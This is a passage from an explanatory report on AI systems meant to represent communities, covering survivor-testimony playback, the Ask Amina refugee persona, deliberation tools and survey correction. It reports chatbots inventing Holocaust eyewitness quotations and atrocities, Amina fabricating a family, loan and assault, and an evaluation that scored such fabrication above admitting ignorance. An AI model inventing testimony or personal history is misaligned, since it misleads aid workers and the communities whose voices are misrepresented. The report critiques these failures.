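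Park and colleagues recruited their participants to match the American population by age, race, gender, region, education and political ideology. But the interviews were in English, and everyone in the final sample had agreed to talk to an AI for two hours and come back two weeks later. The sample also included only 154 Black participants and 53 Asian participants. Even if participants had been recruited at random and simulated perfectly, an estimate for Black Americans would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one for Asian Americans about 13.

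As with personas, generating more twins doesn't solve this. When Verasight tested common industry methods, increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Averaging over many twins doesn't remove the first part of the error either, because every twin runs on the same model and can share its biases. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, twins were more trusting of other people than the people they simulated were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. For a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The researchers estimate that this makes the twins' average about as imprecise as the average answer of 10 randomly chosen people. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so results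 for a poor or politically marginal community are likely to be worse.

Individual accuracy scores are not enough for an agency to decide whether to skip a survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that existing tests mainly show how well digital twins predict answers, which doesn't establish how many real people an organisation could avoid surveying.

In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, which is recruited by random sampling. Gallup and Simile used the interviews to build a simulated twin of each person. In early results for the general population, the twins' answers were close enough to people's real answers for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. Gallup is now testing how well the twins reproduce differences between groups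 and how quickly they go out of date. It says it will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion.

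## Answering from recorded testimony and documents

A digital twin's answers are predictions, even when the twin is built from a real interview. A more cautious approach is to use only what people have already said or written. A system can select a recorded answer and play it unchanged, or have a language model write a new answer from retrieved passages. Developers may describe both designs as based on real testimony, but the audience hears the original testimony only in the first.

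### Playing back a recorded answer

Dimensions in Testimony, the best-known system that plays back testimony, comes from an institute at the University of Southern California that records survivors of the Holocaust and other atrocities. A museum visitor speaks to a survivor on a large screen and hears the survivor reply. USC Shoah Foundation's *What is Dimensions in Testimony?* explains how it works:

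1. An interviewer asks the survivor about 1,000 questions, and the team saves each answer as a separate video clip.
2. A visitor asks a question aloud, and software turns it into search terms.
3. The software finds the recorded answer that fits best and plays it.
4. Staff later review the logs and link questions to better clips where the software chose badly.

Staff can change which clip follows a question, but the foundation promises survivors and their families that it won't edit the answers.

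Visitors rarely use the interviewer's exact words, so the software can't rely on finding the same sentence. Traum explains in *Using Dialogue System Technology to Support Interactive History Learning* that the software learns from questions paired with suitable answers. For a new question, it estimates how likely each word is to appear in a good answer, then ranks the recorded answers. A question about food might make "soup" more likely, so a clip about camp rations could rank first even if the survivor never says "food". Before automating this step, the developers had people choose clips by hand while testers asked whatever they liked. These sessions showed which answers were missing and gave the software examples to learn from.

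A 2025 installation in New York follows the same principle. According to its press release, quoted in Time Out (2025), the technology "does not interpret, imagine, manipulate nor generate new or composite responses".

### When no clip fits

Leask and Nally (2026), in *AI-mediated Holocaust survivor testimony and historical consciousness*, write that a user can "ideally" ask any question and get an accurate response, but early visitors often did not get one. Lycan and Artstein (2017), in *Direct and Mediated Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor*, studied about 2,000 exchanges at each of two American museums in 2015 and 2016. Both museums used more than 1,600 recorded clips of the survivor Pinchas Gutter. In Illinois, a guide usually asked the questions, while visitors in Washington spoke to the system themselves.

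| What the system did | Illinois | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Played a relevant clip | 1,411 | 1,268 |
| Played an unsuitable clip | 379 | 448 |
| Gave no direct answer, and had none to give | 163 | 243 |
| Gave no direct answer, but had a suitable clip | 50 | 36 |

Overall, the system responded badly 21% of the time in Illinois and 24% in Washington. Those rates are for an early version, and staff corrections should have improved it since. The system was far more likely to play an unsuitable clip than to overlook a suitable one, so when it made an error, visitors usually heard Gutter's real words as the answer to a question he hadn't been asked.

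In a conversation that Traum reproduces, a visitor asks what it was like in a concentration camp, and Gutter's reply begins, "i had one friend in the camp". He seems to have recorded that reply to a question about friendship. The visitor still learns something about camp life, but a clip that begins with "yes" or "never" could seriously misrepresent Gutter if the software matched it to the wrong question.

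The organisation behind a hologram of another survivor, Sonia Warshawski, writes in an opinion article for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "If Sonia never said something, the system does not say it for her." This is a good rule, but the software has to detect when no clip fits. In Illinois, the Gutter system played clips with the lowest relevance rating 311 times, nearly twice as often as it correctly gave no direct answer.

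Even with perfect matching, a recorded witness speaks for only one person. Museums can record more witnesses, and in August 2025 the Illinois museum added Kizito Kalima, a Tutsi survivor of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda (Axios, *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives*, 2025). But Kalima's answers don't show what most Tutsi survivors think. They also don't change after the recording, so they are better suited to history than to aid work.

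### Writing a new answer from retrieved passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can answer questions that nobody recorded an answer to. A typical system works like this:

1. Developers collect documents, such as interviews, surveys and news articles, into a knowledge base.
2. Software cuts the documents into short passages and computes an embedding for each one.
3. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and ranks the passages by how similar they are to it.
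4. It puts the top few passages into the model's prompt, with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes the answer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of a passage. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the question and passage have little in common.

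The retrieval score measures how well a passage fits the topic, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose someone asks whether women feel safe collecting firewood. An agency's sentence, "Women report insecurity during firewood collection", would probably score higher than a woman's own words, "I only go with my sister since what happened to our neighbour." Her answer mentions neither firewood nor safety, so it may never reach the model. Developers can reduce the problem by labelling each passage with its author and searching community members' own words first.

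The model can also combine different people's testimonies into one account. If one woman describes losing her cattle and another describes crossing the border at night, the model may write, "I lost my cattle and crossed the border at night," a story neither woman told. Composites can be honest if the audience knows what they are. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024) describes a project called Let Them Speak, which groups excerpts from many survivors' testimonies to show experiences that victims who did not survive probably shared. The project presents the excerpts as shared experiences, not as one person's life.

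Cutting documents into passages can also separate a statement from its source. A report may give the date and place of a discussion on page 2 but quote a speaker on page 30. The passage from page 30 then contains "we have no school" without showing who said it, where or when. UN Bangladesh's quotation codes would solve much of this problem if the software stored the code with each quotation.

Asking the model to write as "I" creates a further problem, because it then has to speak as a person who doesn't exist. If it answers as a refugee, it has to give that refugee a family and a reason for leaving home, which no passage can supply. A system that reports what others have said doesn't need these details to state that two women described the same fear.

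### Invented witnesses

Makhortykh warned in his report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress that chatbots were already inventing Holocaust testimony. When users asked about lesser-known massacres, Google's Bard sometimes made up eyewitness quotations. ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign of mass murder in rivers and lakes that never took place. When asked about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, Ukraine, Bard repeated details from the better-known massacre at Babyn Yar, so it misstated how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

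Those chatbots are out of date and their error rates can't be applied to current models, but the pattern is still a useful warning for anyone building a retrieval system. Where Makhortykh found little information about an event, the chatbots filled the gap with material about a similar one. A model could do the same for a small refugee camp if the search returned nothing useful and its training text covered a larger camp nearby. Refusals and errors also varied with the language of the prompt. In a study of 74 prompts about the Holocaust in Ukraine, Bard declined to answer 1% of them in English but more than 30% in Russian, while ChatGPT made the most factual errors in Ukrainian.

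Fabricated testimony can also make people doubt real testimony. Once people know that software can produce a convincing survivor, anyone who wants to deny a real recording can call it fake. Fakes about the Holocaust have since become common on social media. In about two months, Possin (2026) collected 100 Facebook posts for *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, an analysis of AI fakes about concentration camps.

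Some institutions are nevertheless moving from playing recorded testimony to creating synthetic witnesses. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, condemns Germany's Social Democratic Party for using AI to make a woman persecuted by the Nazis "speak", and reports that other institutions plan avatars of witnesses. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, are more open to the idea, and assess generative copies of survivors using a general test for digital copies of people. Part of the test is whether the situation requires the real person's presence. But they define Holocaust testimony as first-hand recollection of personal history, so by their definition a sentence the survivor never said is not testimony, even if it fits the rest of the interview.

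### Checking a claim against its passage

A link beside an answer proves only that the model cited a source. Early chatbots could cite sources that didn't exist, and Makhortykh gives ChatGPT's made-up references as a common example. A retrieval system can link to a real passage and still misreport it, so a checker has to compare each claim in the answer with the passage it cites.

Suppose the passage reads: "Of nine women in a March discussion group, four said they feared going out for firewood. Two said they would prefer cash to food parcels." The table shows how a checker might judge five claims that cite it.

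| Claim | Does it follow from the passage? |
|---|---|
| Some women fear going out for firewood. | Yes, as of March |
| Most women in the camp fear going out for firewood. | No, four of nine women in one group said so |
| Women want cash instead of food parcels. | No, only two of the nine said so |
| Women fear armed men on the way to collect firewood. | No, the passage gives no reason for the fear |
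| "I'm afraid to go out for firewood." | Only as a report of what one of the four said |

All five claims are on the right topic, so any of them could seem well supported after a quick look at the source. The differences are in small words like "some" and "most", in details the passage lacks, and in who is speaking.

Two measures can summarise the results of such a check:

- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their cited passages fully support.
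- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

If an answer makes ten claims and its cited passages support eight, citation recall is 80%. If nine of its 12 citations support the claims they are attached to, citation precision is 75%. Even when most claims are supported, many answers can contain an unsupported one. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim.

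Another language model can quickly compare each claim with its passage, but people should check a sample of its judgements, particularly when the testimony is in a language the model handles poorly. They should also look at passages that the system didn't retrieve. Suppose 10% of the interviews in a store express a minority view. A system that picked five interviews at random would miss that view 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and one that ranked interviews by similarity could miss it every time. The answer could then leave out a disagreement even if the passages supported every claim in it.

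### Ask Amina

United Nations University (UNU), a UN research institution, built Ask Amina, a public talking video avatar of a fictional refugee that answers from retrieved documents (Albrecht, 2025, *Does the United Nations need agents?*). Amina is a middle-aged woman who lives in Metche, a camp in eastern Chad that mostly houses Masalit people who fled the war in Sudan's Darfur region. UNU wanted aid workers to be able to ask about refugees' experiences and get answers close to those of real refugees. One proposed use was to help agencies quickly convince donors of which group most needed aid.

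The team built Amina from existing documents. Albrecht writes that software called an "anthropologist agent" collected and organised several dozen surveys, reports and articles by UN agencies, charities and researchers. It also gathered a similar amount of cultural material, including literature, folklore, religious texts, local news, social media and discussions among Sudanese people living abroad. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant sections of this material, and a language model uses them to write a reply in Amina's voice.

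In SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025), an attendee at the workshop where UNU presented the project disputes part of this account. The attendee describes a talking avatar connected to a curated knowledge base and says that no software gathered the material autonomously.

Much of the material, whoever gathered it, was probably about refugees in Metche rather than by them. Albrecht acknowledges that internet access is very limited in the region and that fighters deliberately destroyed telephone and internet infrastructure in Darfur. He expects people in nearby towns and the diaspora to fill the gap. But a Sudanese student posting from Cairo may have a very different life from a mother in a camp in Chad, and the system doesn't show users whose words it is drawing on.

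In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the reporter asked the avatar Amina how it came to be in the camp. It replied that it had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was now trying to keep its children safe. The story is plausible, because many people did flee that city. In UNU's test, the avatar also said it had three children, had borrowed money for food, and had been physically assaulted on the way to Chad. No passage could support these claims about Amina's life, because Amina isn't a real person.

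### What the 80% score measured

Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions based on four sources outside its knowledge base. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most likely answer among real refugees. Amina answered 16 correctly, the 80% that UNU reports.

| Source of the questions | Matches | Whom the figures describe |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition survey, 2021 | 2 of 4 | Refugees in Chad before the current war |
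| Food assistance survey, 2021 | 2 of 3 | Refugees in Chad's camps before the current war |
| Norwegian Refugee Council article, 2025 | 8 of 8 | People displaced from Sudan to Chad |
| UNHCR survey, 2024 | 4 of 5 | New arrivals at two border entry points |

Twenty questions are too few for a precise score. Even if they were a random sample of everything an aid worker might ask, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. None of the four sources is a survey of Metche itself, and two of them date from before the war Amina's character is supposed to have fled.

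The perfect score on the Norwegian Refugee Council's article is also weaker evidence than it looks. Amina was asked whether most refugees in the camp were women and children, and later who made up the majority of refugees from Sudan. Both times it gave the article's figure of nearly 90%, which a well-informed aid worker could have given without knowing what any refugee thought.

Another question asked whether education, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge for children. Albrecht counted "education" as correct because 83% of children had no access to school, but that figure doesn't show that refugees considered education a bigger problem than hunger. Without this question, the two about women and children, and two others about general conditions in the camp, the score falls to 11 out of 15, or 73%.

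Twelve of the questions called for a yes or a no, and "yes" was the majority answer to ten of them. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched the majority on those ten, while Amina matched it on eight. Amina never answered "no" to any of the twelve, so the test can't show whether Amina would recognise something that most refugees haven't experienced.

The two questions with a majority answer of "no" were both about education, and Amina got both wrong. It answered that it had gone to school in Sudan, though 77% of the women in the survey had no education. It also answered that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, though 54% of surveyed households reported that theirs had not. This may be because people who write online about life in Darfur have usually been to school. An aid worker who trusted these answers might hand out written health advice that many women in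 the camp couldn't read.

Amina's other two errors were arguably its most honest answers. When asked whether it had anaemia, it said that it had no diagnosis but that many people in the camp were at risk. When asked about measles vaccination, it said that it had no records and wasn't sure. Both answers were scored as wrong because most refugees were anaemic and most were vaccinated, while the invented loan and assault were scored as right. Amina therefore scored better when it made up details of a typical refugee's life than when it admitted that it didn't know.

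Amina could have scored perfectly and still left out much of what refugees reported. In the survey, 58% had borrowed money, but Amina could give only one answer, and "yes" counted as fully correct. The most commonly reported dangers of the journey were physical assault (36%) and extortion (32%). Amina named both as well as illegal taxes, three of the four options, and this also counted as a match. Showing how refugees' experiences differ would require a set of answers that researchers could compare with the real distribution.

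Albrecht calls the test a preliminary pilot, notes that 20 questions are a small sample, and warns that Amina might answer differently if asked again. He also admits that nobody outside the company can know what the language model learned in training, so it may have seen the surveys even though they weren't in the knowledge base. He is less careful in a later blog post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), where he writes that the questions were "not included in her training data".

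### What the workshop made of it

UNU presented Amina in May 2025 to an audience that included aid workers, conflict mediators and researchers. Several asked why anyone needed a synthetic refugee when millions of real ones could speak for themselves. Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at UNHCR, made this objection, according to SCTY. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University argued that "having one voice stand in for millions" misrepresents them and is not participation.

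An anonymous participant asked whether agencies would be talking to themselves if the avatars reflected the agencies' own reports. This is a basic objection to Amina's design. If an agency's report omits a problem, a persona built from that report will probably leave it out too. The agency might then take the persona's omission as further evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

Albrecht reports that other participants feared the avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Amina's published answers somewhat support this concern. All 20 end by offering to tell the user more, like a customer-service chatbot. When asked about the dangers of its journey, Amina described an assault and extortion, then added that it was "happy to share" more.

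The politeness is even more noticeable when Amina talks with UNU's other persona, Abdalla, a fictional commander in the Rapid Support Forces. The group has driven many people out of Darfur, and Human Rights Watch has accused it of crimes against humanity. Abdalla called Amina's perspective "very important" and spoke of his duty to rebuild "our community". Albrecht found the points of agreement surprising and thought such conversations might reveal common ground. But language models trained as assistants tend to be agreeable, and UNU didn't compare this conversation with anything a real commander had said to a refugee.

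Participants saw some uses for the personas. Colonel Matt Dawson of the US Army thought they could help young officers prepare for negotiations, though he asked how accurate they would need to be. Others suggested aid workers could use them to examine their own assumptions before meeting refugees. Liselott Hitz, who led the research on the personas, described Amina as a quick demonstration meant to raise these questions before someone deployed a real product.

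Albrecht also treats Amina as an experiment. He recommends that such systems show which parts of the knowledge base they used and supplement surveys where surveys are possible, and that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve Amina. His main argument for using personas is that in emergencies such as wars and epidemics, when an agency may be unable to ask anyone, a persona's answers may be better than no data.

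But an agency that can't run a survey still has the documents in the knowledge base. A retrieval system could quote them directly, with each document's date and source, and report when it found nothing relevant. Having Amina deliver the same information adds a made-up family and journey, and makes it harder for the agency to notice that a figure is four years old.

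## Summaries and joint statements that members can approve

Ask Amina can answer questions about refugees without any refugee approving the answers. Other systems start from what members say now and bring the result back to them. Ratification means approval of a summary or statement by the people whose views it reports. A typical process works like this:

1. Organisers ask a question, and members answer in their own words.
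2. Software groups similar answers, or groups people who tend to agree.
3. A language model drafts a summary or a joint statement.
4. Members rate the draft, criticise it or edit it.
5. The model revises the draft, and members rate it again.

Some platforms don't use a language model to draft statements. On Polis, which Taiwan has used for national policymaking, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that represent the main viewpoints. Participants write every statement, but there may not be one that suits a whole group. A language model can write one that does, but members need to check it because none of them wrote it.

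### The Habermas Machine

The founding experiment used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the machine works and what has to happen before anyone uses it for real decisions.

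Participants worked in groups of up to five but never spoke to one another. Each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the statements. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the group received the top-ranked statements.

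The real participants then ranked those statements and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to draft new versions, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

The machine can combine rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Suppose five people discuss the voting age, and the machine has three drafts. Draft A would lower the age to 16, draft B would try this in local elections first, and draft C would keep it at 18.

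| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

Draft B beats both A and C by three to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. That is a sensible result for a group looking for common ground, but a joint statement that a group would accept can still fail to show what its members think. An official who read only draft B wouldn't learn that four of the five wanted something else, or that they wanted opposite things.

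### How it compared with human mediators

The experiment ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority, just over 56%, preferred the machine's statements. The machine took seconds to produce each statement, while the people playing the mediator took several minutes.

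Groups were less divided after the process. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had spent. Majority and minority opinions influenced the first statements in proportion to their size, but the critiques gave minority opinions more than a proportional influence on the revised statements. Asking people to critique a draft may therefore bring back views that the draft left out.

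The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular. The reward model was trained on real participants' rankings and predicted people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time. An organisation that only asks a chatbot for a consensus statement gets neither a simulated election nor a model trained on participants' rankings.

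Tessler and colleagues trained the machine on a convenience sample of 2,110 people, with too few over-65s, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* calls the whole sample representative. A later, demographically representative sample gave similar results. They still want separate tests for different groups, because a reward model may be inaccurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and its errors would count against those people in every simulated election.

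Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, accepts the results but questions what they show. High rankings could mean that participants thought through one another's reasons, or only that the machine produced wording nobody minded. The difference matters less to someone who wants a text people can sign than to someone who wants to know what those people believe.

### Larger groups and absent members

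Tessler and colleagues worry that in a large group, a machine that aims only for approval might write short, bland statements. They also note that it is hard to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

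It could also filter out minority views. If 10% of residents hold a view and organisers assign seats at random, the chance that they form a majority at even one of the 100 tables is less than 2%. A view that loses a little influence at every table may have no influence on the final statement, unless the machine has instructions to pass dissent upwards.

Members' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. But if the representatives also approve the final statement, the members haven't ratified it. Some people may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. Approval ratings from such a process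 leave out the views of sceptics who decline to join.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that represents a divided group with a slate of statements, which can contradict one another, rather than a single statement. The method matches each person to one statement. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, so five statements for 100 people would represent 20 people each.

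The method mathematically guarantees that if at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some possible statement *θ* or higher, at least one of them gets a statement that he or she rates *θ* or higher. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that participants submitted.

The method builds the slate by first finding the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone else. Suppose 100 patients each want one change at their clinic: 45 want evening appointments, 25 want a nurse's phone line, 20 want home visits and 10 want interpreters. Each patient gives 6 out of 6 to a statement about the change they want, and less to any other statement.

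| Statement | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Evening appointments | 20 of the 45 |
| Evening appointments, perhaps with different reasons | 20 more of the 45 |
| A nurse's phone line | 20 of the 25 |
| Home visits | All 20 |
| A compromise | The 10 who want interpreters and the 10 people left over |

The group of 20 patients who want home visits is just large enough to guarantee that at least one of them receives a statement they rate 6 or higher. If all of them had received statements they rated below 6, then all 20 would still have been waiting just before the method set aside the first of them, and a statement that all 20 rated 6 would have been available. The method would have chosen that statement or one just as good, so the first patient set aside would have received a statement they rated at least 6, which contradicts the assumption.

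The guarantee promises this to only one member of the group. If one of the 20 liked the evening statement just as much and joined that group instead, the other 19 would be too few for the guarantee to apply. The 10 patients who want interpreters are also too few. Their compromise might say only that the clinic should be "easier to use", without mentioning language. With a slate of ten statements, 10 people would be enough. Whoever chooses the length of the slate therefore decides how small a minority can be and still be guaranteed a place on it.

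### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the model predicts every person's rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Given a person's written opinions and four of their ratings, it predicted a fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

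*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, works out how errors weaken the guarantee. Let *β* be the largest error in any predicted rating, and let *γ* be the share of possible supporters that the model's statements are sure to win. If the model makes no other kinds of error, a group has to be 1/*γ* times as large to qualify, and its best-served member may get a statement up to 2*β* points worse. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.8, a group would need 25 people out of 100 instead of 20, and at least one of them would be sure of a statement within two points of the one they could all have shared. GPT-4o's 0.93 was an average error, so its largest errors were bigger and the real guarantee was weaker than *β* = 0.93 would give.

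Better models should make smaller errors, but only people can confirm that a set of statements represents them. Fish and colleagues collected views on abortion from 100 US residents, reduced them to five statements, and showed these to 100 other residents. After the researchers matched each person to a statement, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one chose a rating below "well". This is strong evidence, since few topics divide Americans more. It also counts against Flechtner's doubt that models can predict people's preferences on contested topics. But the first 100 residents, whose views the statements summarized, didn't rate them.

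Boehmer and colleagues limited the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so that larger groups get more space. They tried this on patients' reviews of medicines and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their slates of statements averaged 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when they just gave GPT-4o all the comments and asked for a proportional summary. The ratings came from GPT-4o with a different prompt, because the researchers couldn't ask the reviewers. The comparison therefore supports the method's design but doesn't show that the patients felt represented.

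### When summaries lose minority views

Most consultations produce one summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models write such summaries for questions about technology and public policy. For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They then scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it covered each opinion.

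| How the researchers identified minority opinions | Tariffs: gap in coverage | AI: gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People said that their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion unlike others | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. The observed gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The two ways of identifying minority opinions picked out mostly different people. Those who thought of themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly and made common points. The software picked out rare arguments, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but the people who made them often didn't think of themselves as a minority. Summaries covered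 both kinds of opinion less well.

A small model trained on people's ratings of summaries did the scoring. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. This is better than the general-purpose models achieved but far from perfect, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The people with minority views were not asked whether the summaries had left their views out.

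Asking a second model to check the summary may not help much. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), several models interpreted 1,260 public comments on which foods American shops must stock to accept food benefits. Switching models changed the results more than rewording the prompt did. Detailed instructions from an expert made the models agree, but only by suppressing their different readings of the comments. A human annotator who revised the labels often added interpretations that none of the models had offered.

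*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews a method that has a model estimate how common each opinion is before summarising them. With large models, this can improve coverage of minority views, but it is less reliable with small ones. For parliamentary debates, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) proposes extracting what a summary attributes to each speaker, which shows whom the summary left out or misreported.

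Organisers can also use members' approval to find what a summary omits, if they look beyond the total. When 90% of members approve a summary, the other 10% may be the people whose views it left out. Organisers can check by asking those who reject it what is missing, then comparing approval rates among people who gave different answers at the start.

### Debates among synthetic people

In a simulated deliberation, no members take part. Models prompted with personas argue with one another, and the organiser reads the positions they reach. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a September 2026 study, tested this with 640 Korean personas and six models, including GPT-6-sol.

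The researchers first compared the personas' opinions with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. GPT-6-sol's figures for demographic groups were off by 29 percentage points on average. When a survey showed that one group favoured a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

In each debate, six personas, three on each side, spoke in turn for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. When the researchers repeated the exercise but hid every persona's words from the others, five of the six models ended up with nearly the same split of opinion, so most of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on what the other personas said.

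The researchers then recreated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They built 498 personas from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29–89% |
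| After studying the arguments | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority against the reactors, while the real panel recommended finishing them. A government that relied on any of the simulations would therefore have got the opposite answer from the one its citizens gave, though the models gave the correct outcome when asked directly. The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real session, which lasted three days and had experts and moderators, and each persona was based on only five facts about a person.

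*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 American event that brought together 526 registered voters. The voters answered the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings and discussing them. Wali and Tayyab gave the briefings to matching personas and measured how their answers changed. The table shows the average change in hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

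| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

None of the five models, which were frontier models at release but are no longer current, matched the voters. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the other three models' personas softened five to seven times as much as the voters did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the voters also talked to one another and to experts. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek also simulated only 100 people each. But a further test suggests that the missing discussion is unlikely to explain the mismatch. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility among GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas fell by 0.75 points, more than three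 times the change among voters who had spent their time on politics.

Flechtner compared 1,980 runs, most of them discussions among five AI agents, with surveys of 407 people from 12 citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones for respect and reasoning. But the agents' opinions started out only about a third as varied as people's. They also moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together. In a small trial, personas based on real participants' views made the agents more varied than people, but their discussions still didn't bring their reasons and preferences into line as human deliberation does.

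*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests using simulated debates for the smaller task of raising arguments for people to consider. Those arguments would still need checking. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that models wrote on behalf of interest groups with real comments on proposed US regulations. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on topic but made a point that no real commenter had made. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, they agreed least often for labour groups, 44% of the time compared with 54% for other groups. Some of the new points might be useful in the first step of a consultation, as suggestions that members can take up or reject, but including them in a report of what workers want would attribute invented views to workers.

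## Correcting predicted survey results with a small human sample

Community members can judge whether a summary reports their views, but they can't tell from reading "62% support this policy" whether the figure is right. To check it, researchers have to ask some members the survey question itself. They then measure how far off the model's predictions were for those members and adjust the overall estimate by that amount. This correction is called rectification.

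### The correction step by step

The method needs a large file of profiles, such as census records, that gives people's age, sex, education and so on but not their opinions. A model predicts an answer for each profile. Researchers then put the question to a small random sample of the same population, and the model predicts those people's answers too, without seeing them. A formula combines the results:

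corrected estimate = mean prediction over the large set + mean of (real answer − prediction) over the people asked

Suppose a model predicts 62% support for a policy across 10,000 profiles. Researchers ask 200 people, and 48% support it, though the model had predicted 60% for the same 200. The predictions were 12 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50%.

This is 2 points higher than the 48% found among the 200 people. The model predicted 60% support in the sample and 62% in the large file, which suggests that the sample happened to include too few likely supporters, so the formula adds the 2-point difference. If the model overstates support by the same amount in both sets, the error cancels out.

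*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its current name and showed how to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid however poor the predictions are. In the basic version, the sample and the profiles must come from the same population, and the model must not have trained on the sample's answers. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to a method that survey statisticians published in 1976, so researchers who apply it to language models can draw on fifty years of work on its strengths and weaknesses.

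### When predictions make an estimate more precise

Correction removes the model's average error but adds some random error, because researchers measure that average on only a few people. The standard error, which describes the typical size of the random error, is

√(variance of (answer − prediction) / *n* + variance of predictions / *N*)

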